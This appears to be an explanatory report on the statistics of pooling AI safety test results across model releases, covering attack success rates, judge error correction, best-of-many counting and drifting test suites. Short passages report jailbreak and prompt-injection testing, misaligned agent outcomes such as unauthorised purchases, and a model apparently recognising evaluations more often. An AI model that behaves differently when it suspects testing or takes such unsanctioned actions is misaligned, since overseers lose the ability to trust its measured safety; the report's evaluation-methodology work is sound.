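# Pooling AI safety evaluation results across model generations

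## What is being compared when safety results from different models are pooled

Companies that build large AI models test each one for safety before releasing it. They give the model harmful requests and requests that only look harmful, and count how often it responds the way the company wants. They publish the results with the model in a report called a system card, which usually compares the new scores with those of earlier models. Pooling means combining the results of several releases into one estimate, such as an average, a trend, or a general finding that some safety method works. Medical researchers routinely pool clinical trials, but pooling is harder with AI models because developers replace the model every few months and tend to change the tests as well.

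OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to give harmful help despite its safety training. Astra refused more of them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's high refusal rates reflected its robustness training. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, calls the training techniques new and the gain significant.

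It may well be right, but OpenAI also says that attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. An attack tuned to Sol's weaknesses will work less well on a model with different weaknesses, even if that model has just as many. OpenAI said it expected the older models to score lower for this reason. It took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which guards against the possibility that Astra had simply learned the attacks, but doesn't correct for the tuning against older models. OpenAI also says it changed more than the robustness training. It made alignment improvements to the pre-training data and to the grading in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers.

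### Four things that move a score

A safety score depends on the model, the intervention, the test and the norm. The model is the trained network, including its abilities and habits. An intervention is a change meant to make the model safer, such as a training method, a classifier that screens its output, or a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's). The test consists of the prompts, the settings and the judge, which is the person, rule or model used to decide whether a response is unsafe. The norm is the standard the judge is supposed to apply.

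Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, breaks the comparison down differently. On her account, a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. A model therefore has a harm rate only relative to a test and a norm, though people tend to talk as if the rate were a property of the model alone.

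All four can change in a single update. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become much better at handling users in mental distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company had retrained the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It had built new tests and made parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, more explicit about delusions, indirect signs of suicide risk and users' real-world relationships.

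On the new mental health test, compliance with the desired behaviour rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of bad responses fell by about 89%. OpenAI estimated that the share fell by 65% in live traffic. Clinicians who rated responses to difficult conversations found a fall of 39%, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, an older one, and they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time across the areas they rated. These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different quantities, but anyone adding "the October improvement" to a pooled estimate has to pick one.

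The choice of tests matters as much. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scores the August and October versions of the model on thirteen categories of disallowed content. Two of the tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, were new, and OpenAI rightly ran them on the August model too. The average score rises by 13 points across all thirteen categories, but by 5 without the two new ones. The score for extremism falls slightly.

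### Reading the rates

The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge decides that the model gave the harmful output. Gray Swan, a security testing company, attacked both models with instructions hidden in outside content and estimated a success rate of 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario worked.

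The judge can be a person, another model, or a crude rule that searches for certain words. Suppose the norm forbids instructions for making a weapon, and a model apologises and then supplies them anyway. A rule that searches for apologies would record a refusal, while a human reader would record a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for. They treat the observed rate as an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity the tester wants to know, and two rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable.

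A model can get a perfect safety score by declining every request, so developers also measure over-refusal, the share of acceptable requests that a model declines. XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts. A model that declines 25 of them has an over-refusal rate of 10%.

Percentages are awkward to combine when some are close to zero. A fall from 20% to 10% is ten points and a fall from 2% to 1% is one point, yet both halve the rate. Statisticians deal with this by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about -2.2. Measured in log-odds, the two falls are similar in size, at 0.8 and 0.7. An effect measured this way can still differ from model to model, but it doesn't shrink merely because the starting rate was low.

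One table in the Astra card reports tests of OpenAI's models in simulated workplace software. OpenAI counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data sent to the wrong place. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
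| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Each column shows a within-generation contrast, the difference between a model with an intervention and the same model without it. The policy lowered Sol's rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by 0.4. Each row shows a between-generation difference, the gap between two releases, whatever its cause. That gap is 15.4 points without the policy and 5.0 with it. Users get the policy by default, so the 5.0-point gap is closer to the change they would have seen. However, OpenAI deliberately made these tasks adversarial, so the rates won't match those in everyday use.

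The policy cut the odds of a misaligned outcome by about 62% for Sol and about 12% for Astra, which suggests that Astra's low starting rate doesn't fully explain the policy's small effect on it. Astra's training, which taught it to take care with consequential actions, may have already prevented most of the outcomes the policy would have prevented, or the difference between its rates of 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it may be mostly noise. The policy lowered the rate by 12.5 points in Luna and 7.8 points in Terra, the other two GPT-5.6 models, so its effect looks fairly stable within that generation and much smaller in Astra, which is from the next. A simple average of Sol and Astra gives a reduction of 5.6 points, which doesn't describe the policy's effect on either model.

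### Three claims that need different evidence

Developers often conflate three claims: that the newer model is safer, that the intervention worked in its own release, and that interventions of this kind work across releases.

To show that a newer model is safer, a developer has to apply the same test and the same norm to both models. The interventions may differ, because users get the model and its interventions together, but any outside safeguards must be either on for both models or off for both. The developer also has to specify which version of the older model it tested, because versions with the same name can score differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October versions of its predecessor, both called GPT-5. GPT-5.1 Instant scores better than the August version in every category of the main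 test, but slightly worse than the October version in four categories, including mental health.

The baseline can also get worse. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, although rarely in absolute terms. Some of Astra's lead over Sol in staying within its instructions may therefore be a return to an earlier level. One name can also cover several models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the score of GPT-5.5 Instant on requests for help with violent crime rises from 0.913 to 0.967 over two updates. OpenAI rescored all these versions for one table and warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

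The same test may measure different things in two models if one of them recognises more often that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined Astra, found higher rates of this evaluation awareness. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quoted Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, goes further and says its author has yet to see convincing evidence that Astra is more aligned than Sol. That seems too strong as a verdict on the whole card, which also covers jailbreaks and simulated coding work, but it is a fair criticism of any test that a model can recognise as a test.

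Showing that an intervention worked in its own release requires a stricter comparison, in which the model, the test and the norm stay fixed and only the intervention changes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) tested whether training a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe works better than training it to refuse. This required training two variants of one model, one by each method, with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The paper also compared two products, o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the newer method. These also differed in architecture, data and general ability. Both pairs showed similar patterns, which is reassuring, but only the results from the controlled pair can be attributed to the training method.

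A tester can easily compare results with and without a system prompt or a classifier by switching it on and off. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once its system prompt contained the refusal policy. Outside assessors can make such comparisons too. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants of one underlying model with different sets of safeguards.

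The third claim, that a kind of intervention works across releases, requires repeating the within-generation contrast in several generations. The test and the norm must stay the same throughout, or researchers must link the old versions to the new. The interventions must also be similar enough to count as one kind. "Robustness training" could cover almost anything a developer does to make jailbreaks fail, whereas a particular confirmation policy is a text that developers can reuse with the next model.

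A good result in one release isn't enough, as the release after GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that it had adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". SecureBio had also found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outside classifiers off, rarely refused a class of dangerous biology requests, unlike GPT-6 Astra in the same condition. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. The drop between releases doesn't show that robustness training fails, because testing that would require comparing a GPT-6.2 with the training to one without it.

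### Why pool at all

A single model's safety results are usually too few to judge it on those alone. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models or conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the sort of improvement developers like to report. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520, which gives a 23% chance of detecting that drop.

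Severe failures are even rarer. If a model fails on one in a thousand prompts, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of showing no failures. Severe failures are also hard to measure in real traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 100,000 messages would contain about ten, and only some of the replies to those would be bad. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 on live users before launch, it warned that the error bars were wide.

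Waiting for more data doesn't solve this, because the model will have been replaced by then. OpenAI released three successive versions of GPT-5 Instant and its successor between August 15 and November 12, 2025. A study large enough to settle whether an intervention worked on the first version would have finished after that version had been replaced twice.

Pooling makes up the shortage. Suppose a developer tests seven releases with and without the same intervention, on 520 fresh prompts each time. One release alone provides little evidence, but together they supply about 3,640 prompts per condition. That is almost exactly the number Kaur's calculation requires, provided the effect is about the same size in each release. Pooling also helps detect rare failures. If the failure rate is one in a thousand in every release, six such tests would all find no failures only about 4% of the time. The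 prompts have to be fresh, or at least different enough to count as separate evidence, because a seventh run of the same 520 mostly repeats the earlier results.

A better argument for pooling than sample size is that developers nearly always have to make decisions about the next model, which has no results yet. One very large trial on Sol would precisely measure the confirmation policy's effect on Sol, but it wouldn't show whether Sol was typical. Smaller trials on several models with different training and abilities would help answer that question, because they show how much the effect varies between models. Anyone who installs a safeguard on a new model because it worked on older ones is already generalizing across models. A pooled analysis makes that inference explicit and measures the variation, which results from a single release can't show. The variation is large for the confirmation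 policy. Across the two generations in OpenAI's table, the estimated reduction in the odds ranges from an eighth to well over half.

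## When two success rates measure the same thing

A pooled analysis can measure how an effect varies between models only if the scores it combines measure the same quantity. Suppose a hospital reports that 65% of patients on a new drug survived two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survived three. These figures don't show that the new drug works better, because more people survive two years than three on either drug. Chouldechova and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to explain the same mistake with attack success rates, where it is easier to miss because both numbers have the same name.

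A meaningful comparison of two success rates must meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands would have to support the claim being made if their exact values were known. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that the scores must accurately estimate those estimands. A larger sample doesn't help much with either condition, because it only narrows the error bars around what may be the wrong number.

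### Writing down the estimand

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to start with a threat model, which they define in three parts. The success criterion, or norm, defines which responses count as the undesirable behaviour. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts are supposed to represent. The conditions are the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints. Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict, because the success rate is calculated over goals rather than attacks.

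Test prompts often represent the goal distribution badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how an adult website's paid subscriptions work, and answering those wouldn't violate the policies on any reasonable reading. They found that of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly asked for content that would violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. This affects comparisons between generations because developers also try to reduce over-refusal. A newer model that has learned to answer harmless questions about dating apps will score worse on these prompts than a model that declines them.

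The goals can also differ between models within one study. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would abandon correct answers to medical exam questions under pressure. They drew each model's 100 questions from those it had initially answered correctly. Even the most resilient model, o4-mini, abandoned its correct answer on 69% of its questions. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but a stronger model gets a harder set of questions because it initially answers more of the hard ones correctly.

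A made-up case shows how this can reverse a comparison. An older model answers 60 easy questions correctly and gives way on 36 of them, a failure rate of 60%. Its successor correctly answers the same 60 questions and another 30 hard ones. It gives way on 30 of the easy questions and 27 of the hard ones, a failure rate of 63% (57 of 90). The successor has the higher failure rate, even though it does better on the questions both models can answer and keeps more correct answers overall.

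### How many tries the attacker gets

The rule for combining attempts can change a rate more than anything about the model does. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the tester will report a success rate of 1% when counting one try and 98% when counting the best of K = 392, even though the model and the request are the same.

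A published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, reported success rates of 89% for the researchers' own method and 31% for its rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request with their own method and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but generated only one response with the rival method. The researchers' method might still be better, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

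To find out how much the counting method mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 prompts. They took 49 responses to each prompt at each sampling setting, which controls how random the model's wording is, and calculated both kinds of rate from the same responses. On the 13B model, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. The original study had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, but in the re-run most of that effect came from combining random settings with many tries.

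An average can hide this because it doesn't show how the risk is spread over prompts. A model that always complies with 20 prompts out of 100 and never with the other 80 has a one-try rate and a best-of-49 rate of 20%. If a model instead complies with each of the 100 prompts one time in five, its one-try rate is still 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is over 99.9%. More random settings moved Llama 2 some way from the first pattern towards the second, as many prompts that had practically no chance of succeeding gained a small one.

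Nobody can convert a best-of-many rate into a one-try rate, or the reverse, from the published average alone. For example, Gray Swan's rates for Sol and Astra were best-of-15 rates. If the attempts at a given scenario were independent and equally likely to work, Sol's one-try rate could be anything from 2.1% to 27%, and Astra's from 0.6% to 8.5%. The two published rates are comparable with each other because they use the same counting rule, but not with a one-try rate for the next model. A developer who keeps the result of every attempt can calculate whichever rate a later comparison needs, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely log results in enough detail, so the team had to run new experiments.

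Counting many tries also pushes models' success rates close together near 100%. If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries against one model and 2% against another, the best-of-392 rates are 98.1% and 99.96%, so a twofold difference in vulnerability almost disappears. Kaur makes the general point that a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence about which kind it was used on. The many-tries rule is useful for very rare failures, because one-try rates of 0.01% and 0.02% become best-of-392 rates of 3.8% and 7.5%, which a test of ordinary size has some chance of telling apart.

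### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. Real judges make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe them. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it also flags. Let a be the true rate of harmful responses. The judge flags TPR × a of all responses correctly and FPR × (1 − a) of them wrongly, so on average

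score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Two models with the same true rate will therefore get different scores if the judge's error rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems each produce harmful output half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The scores differ despite equal accuracy because most of the judge's errors on the first system are missed harms, while most of its errors on the second are false alarms.

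Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which the judges often mistook a type of safe response from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one. This was rare with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge changed which of two other Claude models looked safer. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

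This problem is especially likely across successive generations because developers change how their models decline requests, as OpenAI did when it stopped training its models to simply refuse. A long answer that discusses a dangerous subject but leaves out the dangerous part is much harder to judge than a short refusal. Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful answers from both generations but wrongly flags 2% of the older model's short refusals and 10% of the newer model's long, safe answers.

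| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful answers the judge flags (TPR) | 95% | 95% |
| Acceptable answers the judge flags (FPR) | 2% | 10% |
| Score | 11.3% | 18.5% |

The older model's score is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.113, and the newer one's is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185. The harm rate appears to have risen by almost two thirds, although it hasn't changed. The bias could as easily lower the newer model's score relative to the older one's and hide a real regression.

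### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation above for a:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it step by step. In the example, the estimator gives (0.113 − 0.02) / 0.93 for the older model and (0.185 − 0.10) / 0.85 for the newer one, both of which equal 10%.

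Getting the error rates is the hard part. People have to label a sample of responses as harmful or acceptable and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The sample must include both harmful responses, to estimate the TPR, and acceptable ones, to estimate the FPR, but their proportions don't have to match the test's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that the correction stayed almost unbiased when the proportions differed, so testers can look for extra harmful responses to label, provided they don't use the judge's verdicts to find them.

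The tester can't safely label one model's responses and apply the resulting error rates to the next model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing labels this way assumes the judge has the same error rates on every model. That assumption fails in the example above. Correcting the newer model's 18.5% with the older model's error rates gives 17.7%, so nearly all of the false increase remains in a figure that appears to have been corrected.

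The number of labels matters too. With 100 hand-labelled acceptable answers from the newer model, uncertainty about the FPR alone makes the 10% estimate uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Reducing this to two points takes about 1,000 labels. When harm is rare, most of the labelling effort should go into acceptable answers, because they are so numerous that even a small FPR produces most of the flags. For example, if one response in a thousand is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable response in a hundred, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms.

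The correction gives meaningless results when there are too few labels or the judge is too weak. It divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies every error when the two rates are close. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, had only three labelled examples of one kind in one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which measured the accuracy of model judges, 30 of 35 corrected values were above 100%, although the ranking of the judges mostly held.

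A judge that flags nothing is an even worse problem in safety testing, where scores of zero are common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the score is zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number, so a developer whose new model scores 0% in some category of harm learns little from correcting the score. The developer would do better to have people read a sample of the responses.

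Another method starts with human labels for some of the tested model's responses and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to reduce noise. It costs more because every new release needs its own labels, but it doesn't assume that the judge treats successive models alike. The extra cost seems worthwhile for comparisons between generations.

### A refusal rule and a harm rule

Correcting the judge's mistakes doesn't help if the judge was set up to measure the wrong thing. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) studied four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each generation, Mitra ran an automated search for attacks that worked, starting from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. Mitra repeated the search so that each model had three runs with different random seeds (the numbers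 that fix a program's random choices). One small Llama model judged every response.

The first version of the paper counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, which gave average success rates of 59.4% for Gemma 1, 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. By this measure, Gemma 3 looked much less safe than the model it replaced, and Mitra reported the difference as statistically significant. The second version, of November 2026, counts only harmful answers. The two success rates are different estimands, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with a vague generality or a misunderstanding, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

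The ordering of the four generations survived the change of rule, with Gemma 3 still the worst and Gemma 4 the best. There was already some reason to trust it. Mitra had also given all four models the 400 HarmBench requests as they stood, without any search, and found the same rise and fall. (This sits awkwardly with the first version's claim that static benchmarks would miss the pattern entirely, since 400 unaltered requests are a static benchmark.)

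The success rate levels reported in the first version did not hold up, and some of its category results should have raised doubts about them. The success rate for misinformation rose from 29% in Gemma 2 to 99% in Gemma 3, which accounts for nearly half of the overall rise if the seven categories are weighted equally. The success rate for copyright was 100% in every generation.

The transfer results changed even more. Mitra had replayed the attacks found against each generation on the other three to see whether old weaknesses persisted. In the first version, these attacks succeeded 44 to 46% of the time on Gemma 3, 14 to 18% on Gemma 4 and about half the time on Gemma 1, which suggested that the generations shared many weaknesses. Under the harm rule, the transfer rates are between 1.4% and 7.9%. Most of the attacks that had seemed to transfer had only produced a response other than a refusal.

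The two rates also count attempts differently. Each search made about 10,000 attempts and kept the best attack it found of each type, so a model's rate against its own attacks is a best-of-many rate. The replayed attacks were each tried only once. Part of the gap between Gemma 3's 68.7% against its own attacks and its roughly 45% against the other models' attacks would therefore have appeared even if all four models had identical weaknesses.

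The claims of statistical significance also had to be removed. With three runs per model, there are 20 ways to divide the six results from two models into groups of three. The most lopsided division, counted in both directions, comes up by chance two times in 20, so a test that compares the observed division with all the possible ones can't give a p-value below 0.10. The first version had used a different method, which gave p = 0.030 for the 23-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 but found no significance in the 35-point fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, even though the runs there varied less. This suggested that three runs were too few for that method.

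Counting only harmful answers is closer to what people mean by safety, but harm is harder to judge than refusal. Mitra had a larger Llama model re-judge 52 responses. The small and large judges agreed 96% of the time on whether a response was a refusal, but their agreement on whether it was harmful had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The small judge labeled all the copyright responses in the sample harmful, while the large one labeled half of them harmful. The harm rule is still a better choice than Mitra's refusal rule, which reliably measures the wrong quantity. But because the harm verdicts are unreliable, the exact percentages deserve little weight until people have checked more of them.

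### When the judge itself is updated

Mitra at least ran the same judge on every model. Many testers use a judge hosted by another company, which can update it without telling them. Researchers ran into this problem before language models became common judges. For years, studies compared models using Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the service in February 2023 to rescore a well-known set of prompts that it had scored by September 2020. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

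Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard that was about six months old and had been adding models as they came out. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. Rescoring mostly lowered the older models' toxicity scores, so comparing a newly added model with the old published scores would have overstated the progress.

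The same thing happens with the language models that now do most of the judging. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five updates changed how severely the judge marked, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A change that large would make students appear to have got much worse even if their essays were the same. Researchers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with human ones, but this can't detect a uniform shift, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged.

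*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared newer and older judges on a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals and found that the newer ones were not consistently stricter. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Gemma was stricter on purpose-built examples, but the difference on ordinary proposals was small enough that it could have been noise. The newer Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a separate, specific rationale for each.

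These failures need different fixes. If an update moves every score by a similar amount, as Qwen's mostly did, a tester can adjust for it. If the update changes which items score higher than others, no adjustment of the old scores will recover the new ones, and the tester has to score everything again. A judge that gives almost everything the same mark no longer distinguishes between items, and Zhang and Yang recommend not using it for that task. The Mistral judge still worked on code reviews, so a tester has to check a judge on the material it will score. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judge are enough to tell which failure has occurred.

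A judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on harm may shift by more or less than one that marks essays or research proposals, but the same precaution applies to both. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of responses with human labels and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since the responses and labels don't change, only a change in the judge can move the scores. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch to a different version of the judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. Sunkavalli found that rescoring only 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five updates.

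If the judge has changed, the cleanest remedy is to run the new judge on the older model's responses, provided the tester saved them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs so they can be rescored, and that readers treat scores for unpublished outputs as out of date. The old judge may no longer be available to run on the new model's responses. One of Sunkavalli's twelve judges became unavailable partway through the study, after its provider classed it as a legacy model.

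## How developers' safety tests change from one release to the next

Developers revise the other parts of a test as well as the judge. System cards show this best because each new card usually includes scores for a few older models, which readers can compare with the scores the developer published before. Anthropic attributes the differences from earlier scores to "routine evaluation updates" in notes under the tables of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24.

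In the main test in these cards, Anthropic sends the model single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, such as child safety and violent extremism. It reports the harmless response rate, the share of responses that didn't help with the harm. Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, scored 97.46% in the July card and 97.98% in its own *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published eight weeks earlier.

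Other models' scores also changed. The table shows the scores of four of these models in the May card, Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 (June 30), the July card and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 (September 1). "API" means the model on its own, as outside programmers use it, and "claude.ai" means the model on Anthropic's consumer site, with the site's system prompt.

| Harmless response rate | May | June | July | September |
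|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, API | 97.98% (± 0.11) | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 97.46% (± 0.13) | – |
| Sonnet 4.6, API | 98.18% (± 0.11) | 97.71% (± 0.13) | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, API | 97.23% (± 0.14) | 95.86% (± 0.24) | – | – |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | – | 98.51% (± 0.14) | 98.51% (± 0.14) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |

The printed intervals cover sampling error, which is how much a score would vary if Anthropic reran the same test on another sample of the same kind. Combining the two intervals for Opus 4.8 gives about ± 0.17 for the difference between its scores (the square root of 0.11² + 0.13²). The actual difference is 0.52, about three times as large. It could not have been predicted from the intervals, because they don't account for changes to the test.

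A half-point difference matters because the gaps between models are often no bigger. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 had improved on Opus 4.7 by over half a point, from 97.43% to 97.98%. The July card lists Opus 4.8 at 97.46%, so comparing that score with Opus 4.7's in the May card would suggest almost no improvement. Mixing cards also exaggerates the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which scored 96.34%. The drop is 1.12 points using the July card's score for Opus 4.8, but 1.64 points using the score from Opus 4.8's own card.

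The shift differs between models, so subtracting half a point from every May score wouldn't correct for it. The scores of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each fell by about half a point between May and June, while Mythos Preview's fell by 1.37. One likely reason is that Anthropic changed how it calculated the scores. In May it averaged each model's results with and without thinking, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. From June it used only the results with thinking for models that customers can use only with thinking, including Mythos Preview.

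Mythos Preview's score also moved on a test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but in the other direction, from 54% appropriate responses in May to 70% in June. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 54%, which matches Mythos Preview's May score but is 16 points below its June score. The intervals on this test are about 14 points either way, so chance could explain both the change between May and June and the apparent decline from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

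Fable 5's score on claude.ai rose by a point between July and September. Its API score stayed at 96.94%, which suggests that the test prompts and the judge hadn't changed. Its over-refusal rate on claude.ai rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. A more cautious system prompt would produce both changes, and Anthropic notes that it often changes its system prompts. If that is the explanation, the choice of baseline matters a lot for judging Fable 5.1, which scored 99.53% on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 appears to have cut harmful responses by two thirds from Fable 5's July level, from 1.49% to 0.47%, but shows no improvement over Fable 5's September score.

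### What Anthropic changed

For the May card, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Opus 4.6 as the judge on the single-request tests. Opus 4.6 gives more scores in the middle of the scale, where the old judge tended towards the extremes, so it catches moderate violations that the old judge may have rated harmless. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of Mythos Preview's own card, puts that model's score at 97.84%, while the May card puts it at 97.23%. The stricter judge probably explains some of the fall.

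In the long-conversation tests, one model plays a user who tries to steer the tested model towards harm. In May, Anthropic updated both the simulated user and the judge from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, and recalibrated a few of the marking schemes. It says the new simulated user is more persuasive and technically detailed, and the new judge slightly stricter. Both changes should lower scores, but Anthropic made them together, so their separate effects can't be worked out from the published scores. Using the new judge to re-mark saved conversations from the old test would isolate the judge's effect. The simulated user is harder to check because it writes each message in response to the tested model, so the conversation differs in every run.

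The policy areas changed as well. According to *Section 8*, Anthropic's tests for Mythos Preview added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child safety categories into one. If the overall rate gives each category equal weight, splitting a category in two doubles the weight of its subject, and merging two categories halves it, so the rate can change even if the models' behavior doesn't.

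Illegal substances, a category new to the tests that spring, was Opus 4.7's weakest area in the single-request test, and Opus 4.8 did about 10 points better on it. If the 16 areas are weighted equally, that gain adds about 0.6 points to the overall rate. This is more than Opus 4.8's whole lead of 0.55 points, so the new category accounts for all of the overall improvement reported in May. The same category accounted for much of the lower scores of Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which tended to give more practical detail than Anthropic wanted when they were trying to make drug use less dangerous.

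A safety test may change even when the cards describe it the same way. All four cards describe the single-request test as covering 16 policy areas in the same seven languages, yet Opus 4.8's score fell by half a point between May and June. The most likely cause is new prompts, since Anthropic says its policy experts keep refreshing them. Opus 4.8's over-refusal rate hardly changed (0.36% in May and 0.35% in June), which also points to a change in the harmful prompts or how they were marked.

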